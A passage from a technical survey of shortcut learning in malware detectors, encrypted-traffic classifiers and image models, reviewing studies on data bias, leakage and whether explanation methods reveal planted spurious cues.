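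Raff and colleagues called this collection Group A and obtained a second, Group B, from an anti-virus company. Group B was meant to represent the programs on ordinary desktop computers, excluding Microsoft's own.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Source of malware | VirusShare | Anti-virus company |
| Source of goodware | Windows installations and a few free programs | The same company, without Microsoft programs |
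| Training files | 445,306 | 400,000 |
| Malicious test files | 43,967 | 40,000 |
| Benign test files | 21,854, all from Windows 8 | 37,349 |

Models trained on Group A failed on Group B, but models trained on Group B did reasonably well on Group A. The "from Microsoft" shortcut explains this asymmetry. A model that relies on Microsoft's traces to identify benign files has no basis for classifying Group B's goodware as benign, because that goodware lacks them. Models trained on Group B could not learn the shortcut for the same reason.

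MalConv's designers therefore trained on Group B and tested on both groups, so Group A tested the model on files from a source not used in training. The next table gives their results after they expanded the training set to about two million files from the same company. Accuracy gives malware and goodware equal weight.

| Test set | MalConv accuracy | MalConv AUC | N-gram accuracy | N-gram AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
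| Group B (same source as training) | 90.9% | 0.982 | 91.6% | 0.970 |
| Group A (different source) | 94.0% | 0.981 | 82.6% | 0.934 |

Tests on Group B alone would have shown the n-gram model to be slightly more accurate than MalConv, but on Group A, which came from a different source than the training data, it was 11.4 points less accurate. The n-gram model had scored 87.0% on Group A when trained on 400,000 files. With five times as much data from the same company, its accuracy there fell by 4.4 points, while MalConv's rose by 5.9 points.

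The n-gram model's accuracy fell by 9 points between the two test sets, but its AUC by only 0.036. AUC depends only on how a model ranks files, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold above which it classifies a file as malware. So some of the lost accuracy may come from a threshold that did not suit the new source. Raff and colleagues had a similar problem in their header study and found that a small amount of additional labelled data could correct it. A badly suited threshold is a much less serious failure than a ranking based on the wrong features.

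MalConv did better on the new source than on the old one, so a held-out source is not always harder. The Windows 8 system files may be easy to recognise as benign. MalConv's good score also doesn't rule out shortcuts that work in both collections. For example, if packing was more common among the malware in both, a model that relied on it would pass this test.

The attribution studies did not settle whether reliance on headers is a bad sign. The header-only network, which reads 328 bytes per file, was slightly more accurate than MalConv on Group A but much less accurate on Group B. This result suggests that at least some header patterns remain useful on files from another source, although MalConv's designers concluded that the same features were not equally useful in both groups.

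The networks trained on random chunks of files failed for a different reason. They had memorised ordinary code, and their accuracy often fell from as much as 95% to between 65% and 80% on new data. Averaging their outputs over several chunks of a file made no difference. Strong measures against memorisation raised test accuracy to the 80% range, still below MalConv's. Memorisation can therefore cause a large drop on new data, as shortcuts can, and the size of the drop isn't enough to tell which is responsible.

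Many researchers have no second source to test on. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) propose making harder tests from public data by grouping malware into families of related programs, so that a detector can be tested on families absent from its training data. This makes memorising known malware less useful, but it does not by itself change where the goodware comes from.

### Apps from different stores

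Malware and goodware often come from different sources in other areas of security research too. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from four leading conferences. They found at least some sampling bias in 90% of the papers, meaning that the data did not represent the real problem well. They found spurious correlations in 20%, but the true share is probably higher because they gave authors the benefit of the doubt and often could not judge papers that made no attempt to explain a model's decisions.

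Arp and colleagues also measured the effect of such a bias on Android malware detectors. They started from AndroZoo, a public collection of more than 11 million apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app stores. Researchers who ignore this will collect goodware mostly from Google Play and malware mostly from other sources.

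They built one data set with this flaw, from 10,000 benign Google Play apps and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. A second data set had the same benign apps, but its 1,000 malicious apps also came from Google Play. They trained and tested two types of detector on each data set. The first type found 96.4% of the malware in the flawed data set but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. The second type found 88.3% and 73.4%. The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

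The first detector's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%, and a researcher who reported only accuracy would have missed most of the problem. Ten of every eleven apps were benign, so a detector that labelled every app benign would have scored 91%.

### Packing as a stand-in for malice

A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a short routine that restores it in memory when it runs. Software companies use packers to make downloads smaller and protect their code from copying. A detector that doesn't run the file reads mostly the packer's output, so if most packed files in its training data are malicious, it can learn to classify files as malicious because they are packed.

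Outside such training data, packing is a much weaker sign of malware. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined files that a security company received from its customers over about three years. Packed files made up 75% of the malware and up to half of the benign files. The paper also cites an earlier study of three million downloads, which found known packers in 58% of malicious files and 54% of benign ones.

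Aghakhani and colleagues then varied the role of packing in the training data. They report results mainly for random forests, which combine many decision trees, using 56,543 engineered features. These are not raw-byte classifiers, but the researchers found similar results with MalConv.

In the simplest experiment, all of the malware in the training data was packed and none of the goodware was. The classifier wrongly flagged 2.6% of unpacked goodware from outside its training data, but 23.4% of packed goodware. It had partly learned to detect packing, though it still classified most packed goodware as benign.

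In a second experiment, the researchers made the packer a shortcut by packing the benign training files with four packers and the malicious ones with five others. They then swapped the two groups of packers in the test files. Depending on how they divided the nine packers, the classifier labelled between 0.01% and 12.57% of the test files correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier had information about both the packer and the original program, but it relied almost entirely on the packer. The packer was also easier to learn, because another classifier could identify a file's packer almost without error.

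Commercial products had a similar weakness. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted packed files to six machine-learning detectors that do not run the files they scan. The detectors flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed goodware, depending on the product and the packer. Many researchers use the verdicts of commercial scanners to label their training data, so packed goodware can enter new data sets as "malware", and detectors trained on them can learn the same shortcut.

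*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) reports more favourable results, as its models performed well on malware protected by off-the-shelf packers. But a detector that flags every packed file would also catch this malware. To rule out that shortcut, a test has to include packed goodware and count the false alarms.

### What replaces packing

Adding packed goodware to the training data reduces false alarms on packed files but can increase them on unpacked ones. Aghakhani and colleagues used nine packers on both malware and goodware and gradually increased the share of packed files among the benign training examples. False alarms on packed goodware fell from 99.8% to 16.0%. In a parallel experiment with files as found in the wild, false alarms on unpacked goodware rose from 3.2% to 16.2% because the classifier was trained on fewer and fewer such files.

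Even with balanced packing, the classifier did not necessarily learn about behaviour. Its most important features included the headers of CAB archives, a Microsoft format for compressed files. In the original collection, 6,717 benign programs contained these headers, compared with only 1,269 malicious ones. Most packers leave the headers readable, so they still helped the classifier separate the classes after packing.

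The researchers then left one packer at a time out of the training data and tested the classifier on files from that packer. The false-alarm rate ranged from 5.2% to 83.1%, and it was high when the packer's output lacked traces that the classifier relied on. The packer with the highest rate removed version information that the classifier had used to recognise goodware. Two other packers had rates of 43.7% and 47.5%, and few of the benign files they had processed contained CAB headers.

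In another experiment, Aghakhani and colleagues encrypted every program so that nothing in the original remained readable. A classifier trained on these files should have done no better than guessing, but it was right 72.7% of the time. The benign programs were larger on average, and the classifier used file size and a measure of randomness that size also affects. When the researchers removed these two features and selected the others again on a balanced set of files, accuracy fell to 50%.

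Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, followed this substitution step by step. From the same collection, they built data sets of 8,792 files in six mixes. Half of each was packed malware, while the goodware ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. For each mix, they trained a neural network on engineered features and approximated it with small decision trees to find which features mattered.

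When all the goodware was unpacked, the top feature in four of five runs was the string "QQSV". It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones. Its four bytes are machine instructions that Mohammed and Zhang trace to Microsoft's compiler, and packing had hidden such instructions in most of the malware. Once the goodware included packed files, the top features were mostly fragments of publishers' certificates. One of them occurred in 2,789 benign files and 180 malicious ones. These fragments remained important even when every file was packed, and a different type of classifier showed much the same pattern.

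Mohammed and Zhang count certificate fragments as artefacts. This is debatable, since a valid certificate is good evidence of where a program came from. However, the classifier could detect certificate bytes but not check whether the certificate was valid.

Their decision trees may also simplify too much. When they repeated the analysis on files from EMBER, the trees put all their weight on a single feature in two of three runs, and the feature was different each time. A classifier with over 95% accuracy probably didn't depend on just one feature. The results for individual features are therefore less certain than the overall shift away from packing, which also fits what Aghakhani and colleagues found with another method.

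### Files from later years

Detectors also have to work on programs written after they were trained. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) compared 30 models under identical conditions. They randomly split 749,986 EMBER files from 2017 or earlier into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, so the test files came from the same source and period as the training files. For later years, they used a second data set, Speakeasy, and sorted its files into ten four-month periods from January 2019 to April 2022.

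Their measure is the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged files that really are malware, with recall $R$, the share of malware that the detector flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The score over time is an average of the scores for the ten periods, weighted by the number of files in each. If $n_i$ is the number of files in period $i$ and $n$ is the total, it is

$$T = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\,F_{1,i}$$

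The table shows five of the 30 models. For each of the five, the researchers chose a threshold that gave a 1% false-alarm rate at the start and kept it for the later files.

| Model | Score at deployment | Score over time |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees with engineered features | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| NGramConv, a small raw-byte network | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| FireEye-style network | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 |
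| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.97 | 0.52 |

These models differ by at most 0.02 at deployment but by up to 0.26 on later files. MalConv matched the model with engineered features in the first test and fell far behind it in the second, so a random split of one data set was almost useless for predicting which of them would do better on later files. Ponte and colleagues conclude that expert knowledge is still valuable in this field.

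The scores do not show how much of the decline comes from shortcuts. Software changes as developers adopt new libraries and build tools, and malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. Even a detector that had learned only genuine signs of malicious behaviour would miss some new kinds of malware. The model with engineered features lost 0.21 as well, and expert-chosen features can include shortcuts too, as the experiments with packing showed.

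The benchmark changes the source as well as the date. EMBER and Speakeasy are different collections from different suppliers, so some of the loss might have occurred even if all the files had been from 2017. The scores of the six models that lasted best support this, because they rose and fell from one period to the next, whereas ageing alone would normally make the last periods the worst. Ponte and colleagues suggest other reasons for the fluctuations, including false timestamps and periods with few files.

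F1 also depends on the proportion of malware. A detector that flagged every file would score 0.67 if half the files were malicious, but only 0.33 if a fifth were. A change in the mix of malware and goodware can therefore raise or lower the score from one period to the next, even if the detector recognises each class as well as before.

Coull and Gardner also tested the FireEye network on files newer than its training data, and its best version reached an AUC of 0.98. AUC and F1 are not directly comparable, and that network was trained on at least ten times as many files. But the result shows that performance does not always collapse on newer files, at least when they come from the same company as the training data.

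Ponte and colleagues also suggest that headers may change more slowly than code. If so, the reliance on headers that Demetrio and colleagues considered a warning sign could help a detector keep working on future malware. Ponte and colleagues' evidence is that some of the models that lasted best divide a file into fixed chunks and take a vote, which they think gives more weight to the headers. However, their scores offer little support for this. Dividing files into chunks lowered MalConv's score for performance over time (from 0.52 to 0.45) and NGramConv's (from 0.70 to 0.63), and it made almost no difference to the FireEye-style network. It helped only a fourth network, which had nearly failed without it.

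### Files with altered bytes

A researcher can test a detector without collecting new files by taking a working program, changing only bytes that have no effect when it runs, and giving the detector both versions. The two files behave identically and have the same author, date and source, so any difference in the detector's output must come from the changed bytes.

An alteration test shows directly whether changing a byte changes the label. Attribution cannot establish this, because its scores depend on the baseline and on blended inputs that match no real program. A byte can have a high score even if changing it to another real value would leave the label the same.

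In 60 malicious programs, Demetrio and colleagues altered header bytes that Windows ignores, and MalConv then labelled 52 of the programs benign. The malicious code in those 52 was intact, so bytes with no bearing on behaviour decided the label.

This result is a worst case because the researchers chose the changes to mislead MalConv. It does not show how often ordinary variation in these bytes affects a label. MalConv may also have been reacting to unfamiliar values rather than to a pattern from its training data.

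Ponte and colleagues tested all 30 models on malware altered in several ways and by different amounts, without changing how the programs behaved. Their robustness score summarises how much of the malware a model still detected as the changes grew larger, from 0 for none to 1 for all. The model with engineered features scored 0.80, the FireEye-style network 0.79 and MalConv 0.18.

Because the FireEye-style network reads only the first 100 KB of a file, changes beyond that point cannot affect it. Ponte and colleagues think this may explain part of its high score, so the gap between the two networks does not necessarily mean that the FireEye-style network had learned better features. MalConv's 0.18 does not measure its reliance on headers in particular, because the alterations also changed bytes outside the header.

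Arp and colleagues altered files to test two systems that identify who wrote a piece of source code, without trying to mislead them. They used 1,632 programs by 204 participants in a programming contest. Many participants pasted the same personal template into every program, including code that the program never used. The researchers suspected that the systems were recognising these templates rather than the participants' programming style. When they removed the unused code from the test files, accuracy fell by 48% for both systems.

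They then removed the unused code from the training files as well and retrained the systems. Accuracy was only 6% and 7% lower than at the start. The original systems had relied heavily on the templates even though the rest of the code contained enough information to identify most of the authors.

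## Shortcut features in classifiers of raw network traffic

Classifiers trained on raw network traffic also learned shortcuts, and some published ones seem to have learned little else. They are a useful comparison because the malware results might be peculiar to Windows programs, which carry many traces of the tools that built them. Network traffic has a very different format, but researchers had a similar reason for training on its raw bytes. *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification* (2018) recommends end-to-end training because new kinds of traffic keep appearing and old ones change, which makes hand-picked features hard to maintain.

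### What encryption leaves readable

Computers send data over a network in packets. Each packet has headers, which include the addresses of the two machines, and usually a payload, which holds the data itself. A connection is the series of packets that two programs exchange in one session. Traffic classifiers usually identify the application or website behind a packet or connection. Network operators once did this by reading payloads, but TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, now encrypts most of them.

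Good encryption makes data look random to anyone without the key. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues point out in *SoK* (2025) that a classifier can learn only the length of text encrypted under TLS 1.3. Many researchers had nevertheless assumed that encrypted payloads contain usable patterns. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most of the proposed classifiers had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because they relied on old data sets.

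In *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much one byte of a payload reveals about a later one. They found almost no such structure in encrypted parts, and much more in the parts that TLS leaves readable, such as the server's opening message. They then scrambled payloads in the first five recorded packets of website visits. Scrambling the first packet, which can contain the server's opening message, lowered their classifier's accuracy from 90.4% to 61.1%, while scrambling the other four lowered it only to 89.0%.

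Headers remain readable, and several of their fields identify a particular connection. The obvious ones are addresses and ports (the numbers that direct a packet to the right program on a machine). Sequence numbers also identify a connection, though less obviously. TCP, the protocol that delivers most web traffic in order, uses them to count the bytes sent so far, starting from a random number. Packets from one connection therefore have sequence numbers close to one another and usually far from those of other connections. A classifier that has seen some of a connection's packets in training can recognise the rest without learning anything about the application.

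### Copying a classifier with a decision tree

Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, inspected published classifiers by building a simpler model that imitates each one. Their tool, Trustee, produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that a person can read. It works as follows:

1. Run the original classifier on its training data and record its outputs.
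2. Train a tree on a random sample, typically 30%, to reproduce these outputs instead of the true labels.
3. Find inputs on which the tree and the classifier disagree, add them to the data with the classifier's outputs, and train again.
4. After about 50 rounds, keep the tree that agrees with the classifier most often and cut it down to the branches that handle the most inputs.
5. Repeat the whole process about ten times and keep the tree that agrees best with the others.

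One of the classifiers was a neural network that detects whether traffic passes through a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to another network. It reads 784 raw bytes per session, and its designers had reported precision and recall of at least 99.9%. Trustee reproduced all of the classifier's decisions on the test data with a decision tree that uses only three bytes.

This happened because of how the data had been recorded. All the ordinary traffic included Ethernet headers, which identify machines on a local network, but about 90% of the VPN traffic did not, so the rest of the data in those samples appeared earlier. The byte the tree tested first was therefore a protocol number in most VPN samples and part of a machine's hardware address in the other samples.

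Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN samples to resemble ordinary traffic. If the network had followed the tree's logic, it would have misclassified all of these samples, but its F1 score stayed at 0.955. The score fell to 0.398 only when they randomised the first 128 bytes. The tree had revealed a real flaw in the data but had not identified the bytes the network depended on. The missing headers changed so many bytes at once that the network could use many others instead of those three. Agreement on every test input is thus weak evidence that two models use the same features.

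Another case went wrong in the opposite direction. A classifier with engineered features appeared to detect Heartbleed, a rare attack, by the size of the server's largest response. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with similar response sizes but one realistic change in the traffic pattern. The classifier missed them all, although the tree's rule, which relied on response size, would probably have caught them.

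They also studied an intrusion detector that reads 4,480 values, mostly individual header bits, from the first five packets of a connection. The tree's top splits used the "time to live" field, a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router lowers by one. In the training data, attacks came from outside the local network and harmless traffic came from inside, so the counter separated the two. The researchers removed this field and other important ones step by step, retraining the detector, and it still scored 0.990 using only the bits of one optional TCP field. On traffic from a university campus, the original detector's average F1 score fell from 0.999 to 0.282, and it missed all 1,344 denial-of-service attempts.

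### Searching the data instead of the model

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, look for shortcuts before anyone trains a classifier. Their method, BiasSeeker, uses a parser to extract every header field from every packet and measures how closely each field is associated with the label. The basic measure is mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)P(y)}$$

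which is zero if field $X$ reveals nothing about label $Y$. A field with many different values, such as a sequence number, can score highly by chance. BiasSeeker therefore subtracts $E$, the score expected if the labels were shuffled, and rescales the result:

$$\mathrm{AMI}(X,Y) = \frac{I(X;Y)-E}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-E}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of how varied the values are. The adjusted score is about 0 for a chance association and 1 for a perfect one. People then examine the highest-ranked fields and decide whether they are meaningfully related to the task.

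Across 19 public data sets, addresses and ports were consistently among the top-ranked features, whether the task involved VPN traffic, malware or applications. Wang and colleagues class these as data leakage, along with the server name that a browser sends when it opens a connection. They group sequence numbers and timestamps separately, because the absolute values identify a session while the differences between packets can be informative.

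A third group reflects network conditions. It includes the TCP window size, which is the amount of data the receiver reports it can accept. Wang and colleagues compared the same applications on a fast, stable network and a slow, unreliable one. The divergence between the two networks' distributions was 2.36 for window size but only 0.05 for packet length.

They then removed suspect fields from six data sets and measured the accuracy of a decision tree and of NetMamba, a pretrained traffic classifier. The table gives NetMamba's accuracy with some of the fields set to zero.

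| Data set | All fields | No addresses or ports | No server name | No sequence or acknowledgement numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 (applications) | 94.7% | 92.1% | 92.9% | 93.6% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 (websites) | 98.9% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| ISCXVPN2016 (VPN and ordinary traffic) | 88.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% | 88.4% |
| SurfsharkVPN (applications over a VPN) | 96.2% | 94.1% | 97.8% | 85.7% |
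| USTC-TFC2016 (malware and ordinary traffic) | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.6% |
| Ransomware (families) | 39.1% | 28.7% | 37.9% | 41.4% |

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy fell on all six data sets when either the addresses and ports or the server name was removed. Their figures support this only for addresses and ports. NetMamba did better on three data sets without the server name. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. The SurfsharkVPN test set, for example, had only about 150 connections per run, so a difference of one percentage point is one or two connections.

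Most of the losses are modest, but they do not establish that the remaining features are sound, because the training and test data still came from the same recordings. Other shortcuts could replace the missing field, as they did in the intrusion detector.

The search can also miss shortcuts that depend on a combination of fields. Wang and colleagues argue that any field a model uses as a shortcut must be associated with the label, so it should appear in the ranking. But a field may be informative only in combination with another. For example, if two header bits are each 0 or 1 at random and the label depends on whether they match, each bit alone has zero mutual information with the label, even though the two together determine it.

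### Packets from one connection in training and test data

Many researchers assign individual packets at random to training or testing, so packets from the same connection end up in both sets. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) compares this with a split that keeps all packets from a connection in the same set. The table shows the results for ET-BERT, a pretrained model, on the task of identifying which of 120 websites a packet belonged to.

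| Split and changes to the data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Packets split at random | 97.4% |
| Packets split at random; sequence and acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomised in the test data only | 19.5% |
| Packets split at random; the same fields randomised in training and test data | 52.2% |
| Connections kept whole | 28.0% |

Leakage may not explain the whole drop from 97.4% to 28.0%, because Zhao and colleagues also balanced the classes in the training data when they kept connections whole. But the result with randomised fields confirms that ET-BERT relied heavily on those fields.

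Randomising a field only in the test data exaggerates its importance, because the model has never seen such inputs. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Shortcut in Generalization* with another pretrained model, YaTC. Its F1 score fell from 99.4% to 88.4% when they set addresses to zero only in the test data, but was 99.5% when they also did so in training. YaTC had used the addresses, but it could be trained to perform as well without them.

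Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Measurement Metrics*, found a similar pattern in a neural network that reads the first 600 bytes of a packet. Its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 50.2% when they masked ports, sequence numbers and acknowledgement numbers in the test data, but a network retrained without these fields reached 91.1%. A tree-based model that received only the ports and the sequence number scored 93.3%. Because models scored above 90% both with ports and sequence numbers alone and without them, high accuracy is very weak evidence of which information a model used.

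Even when each connection is kept whole, the training and test sets can still share traces of the recording, because one machine usually opens many connections. Yu and colleagues also put each machine that opened connections in only one of the two sets. YaTC's average F1 score across classes then fell from 78.3% to 23.2% on ISCXVPN and from 99.1% to 75.2% on USTC-TFC, which includes malware. Separating machines can also reduce the variety of training traffic, which may explain some of the drop.

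### Similarities to malware and differences

Malware and traffic researchers often collect each class separately. In malware research, this produced the "from Microsoft" shortcut. Traffic researchers typically run one application at a time, record the packets and give the whole recording one label. Any property of the machine, network or recording software that differs between recordings can then predict the label.

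Both formats also put metadata in predictable positions near the start of the input, where a neural network can learn it easily. In the VPN detector, even a missing header became a signal, because its absence shifted all the bytes that would have followed it.

But relying on headers is easier to justify in a traffic classifier than in a malware detector. An unpacked program contains readable code that determines what it does, so a detector that ignores the code misses the most relevant evidence. Encrypted traffic has no readable equivalent, so a classifier has to rely mostly on headers, packet sizes and timing. Some header fields are legitimate evidence. For instance, a server's address can be a good clue to the website until the site moves to another server.

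Shortcuts in traffic data can also be much narrower than those in malware. A sequence number is useful only within one connection, while traces of a compiler may recur in programs from many sources over several years, which may be one reason MalConv did well on a second collection. Random splits are also more harmful for traffic data, because a single connection can supply thousands of related packets. The closest equivalent in malware is a family of near-identical files spread across training and test data.

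### Whether pretraining helped

A model such as ET-BERT first learns to predict hidden bytes in unlabelled traffic, and developers then train it further on labelled examples. One might have expected this pretraining to reduce the problem, since the model would ideally have learned general properties of traffic and rely less on accidental patterns in the labelled data.

ET-BERT showed no such benefit. When Zhao and colleagues replaced its pretrained weights with random ones and trained it on the random packet split, its accuracy was 97.1%, almost the same as before. They also froze the pretrained part and trained only a small classifier on its output. This classifier reached 10.9% accuracy on the split that kept connections whole, so pretraining had taught the model little that helped with this task.

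Liu and colleagues trace this partly to a shortcut in the pretraining. ET-BERT reads overlapping pairs of bytes, so the bytes in a hidden pair still appear in the neighbouring pairs. ET-BERT can copy them without learning how different bytes relate to one another. Their own model, AlignTraffic, predicts individual bytes and also learns to match two representations of the same traffic. On the website data, with connections kept whole and identifiers masked, AlignTraffic's average F1 score was 89.2%, compared with 58.5% for tree-based models with engineered features. With the pretrained part frozen, it scored 64.2%, compared with 11.5% for ET-BERT.

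Better pretraining can therefore produce more useful features, but Liu and colleagues still had to mask the identifiers by hand. When they left the identifiers in, ET-BERT's score rose from 60.0% to 85.2% and YaTC's from 74.4% to 92.9%, so pretraining had not stopped either model from using them. AlignTraffic's advantage also depended on the task. On single packets from the same website data, it scored 25.0%, while the models with engineered features scored 63.7%.

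Freezing the pretrained part of a model does not prevent shortcuts either. Zhao and colleagues built Pcap-Encoder and pretrained it to answer questions about packet headers. With the pretrained part frozen, the model identified 71.0% of website packets correctly when connections were kept whole and 85.7% when packets were split at random. Removing the addresses lowered its average F1 score with whole connections from 63.7% to 13.0%. The richer representation gave the small classifier more useful information, but also more identifiers to use as shortcuts. Activation probes are also small classifiers on top of a frozen pretrained model, so they could have the same problem.

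## Experiments with planted shortcuts: can inspection find an unknown one?

Researchers found many shortcuts in malware and traffic classifiers, but they could not count the ones they missed, because nobody knows every cue a real classifier uses. If an auditor finds nothing suspicious in a detector, the detector may have no shortcuts, or the inspection method may be unable to reveal them.

Researchers plant a shortcut to separate these possibilities. They alter the training data so that a chosen cue predicts one of the labels, train a model, confirm that it uses the cue, and then check whether an inspection method reveals it. Most such experiments test the known-cue case, where the inspector already suspects the cue and only has to confirm it. Auditors more often face the unknown-cue case, where they have to notice a cue that nobody has told them to look for, and inspection has worked much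 less well there.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared the two cases directly in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They wanted to resolve a conflict in earlier research. Explanations had exposed some shortcuts, such as a classifier's use of background snow to recognise wolves, but people in several user studies had struggled to find a model's faults with similar explanations.

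The researchers trained image models on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis from a knee X-ray, and identifying dog breeds. In each experiment they planted one of three cues in the training images of a single class: a hospital's text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

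To confirm that a model used a cue, they calculated a spurious score. Take images that lack the cue $c$ and that the model $f$ does not assign to the cue's class $j$. The score is the probability that the model switches to that class when someone adds the cue:

$$S_{c,j} = P\big(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

If the tag moves 90 of 100 such X-rays into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as a shortcut model if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and as a normal model if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

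They then compared explanations from the two kinds of model with three measures:

- **Known-signal detection** takes an image with the cue and compares the shortcut model's explanation with an ideal one that highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- **Cause for concern** takes an image without the cue and compares the explanations from the shortcut model and the normal model. A high value is bad, because someone who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
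- **False alarm** takes an image with the cue and makes the same comparison. A high value is bad here too, because the normal model appears to depend on the cue as much as the shortcut model does.

### Heatmaps

For images, attribution scores form a heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues tested four methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the image), integrated gradients, and guided backpropagation, which keeps only positive signals as it traces the output back through the network. They compared heatmaps using a standard index of visual similarity and treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

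| Cue and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Blur, known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

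All four methods highlighted the tag when it was in the image, and Adebayo and colleagues report similar results for the stripe. None of the methods showed the blur clearly, even to someone who knew about it.

The methods also highlighted cues that a model did not use. The researchers compared normal models' heatmaps for tagged images with the ideal heatmap for a shortcut model. For dog breeds, plain-gradient heatmaps from normal models had a similarity of 0.76 to this ideal, while those from shortcut models had a similarity of only 0.71, so anyone relying on them would have suspected the wrong model.

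The cause-for-concern values are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from them that heatmaps of ordinary images do not reveal an unknown tag. But most of the values for the tag are below 0.4, which is weak similarity on their scale, so the two models' heatmaps differed. This difference is of little use to an auditor, who has no normal model for comparison and cannot see a highlighted tag in an image that has no tag. The heatmaps of two normal models might also differ just as much.

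### Concepts and influential training examples

The second type of explanation was concept activation (TCAV), which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies. The user collects images that show the concept and trains a linear probe to recognise them from the image model's activations. The probe's direction represents the concept, and TCAV measures how the class score responds to a small change in the activations along that direction.

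For the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were parts that radiologists check, such as finger joints and the wrist. When Adebayo and colleagues added the planted cue as a concept, TCAV revealed the models' reliance on the tag and the stripe, but not on the blur. When they tested only the ordinary concepts, they found no significant difference between shortcut models and normal ones. So an auditor who didn't think to test for hospital tags would see no sign that a model relied on them.

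They also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and proposes these as concepts, so the user does not have to supply any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and failed on the stripe and the blur.

The third type of explanation ranks training examples by their influence on the model's result for a chosen test image. When the test image had a tag, the top of the ranking contained more tagged images for a shortcut model than for a normal one. To find the shortcut this way, however, the user has to choose a tagged test image and then notice what the top examples have in common. A common quality check for these rankings, the share of top examples that belong to the test image's true class, was misleading because it rose in shortcut models. The explanations therefore looked more sensible when the model was less trustworthy.

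### A study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible shortcuts. Participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, TCAV results, influential training examples or, in a control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

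| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the shortcut model only when they had both a warning and TCAV results. Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is the middle of the scale. Participants who saw influential examples also gave the normal model a 3, so their doubts had little to do with the shortcut.

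Specialists might do better than this group, in which 52 people were unfamiliar with machine learning. But a warning alone did not help with heatmaps, the kind of explanation researchers have used most on malware detectors.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these three measures are hard to interpret and cannot compare different types of explanation. To demonstrate the problem, they made artificial heatmaps for a simple task. Perfect heatmaps scored 1.000 for known-signal detection, but pure noise scored 0.965. A high similarity score may therefore be weak evidence that a heatmap is informative.

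Cardozo and colleagues proposed replacing the human judge with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether a shortcut model or a normal model produced it. The classifier's accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For each planted cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 normal ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

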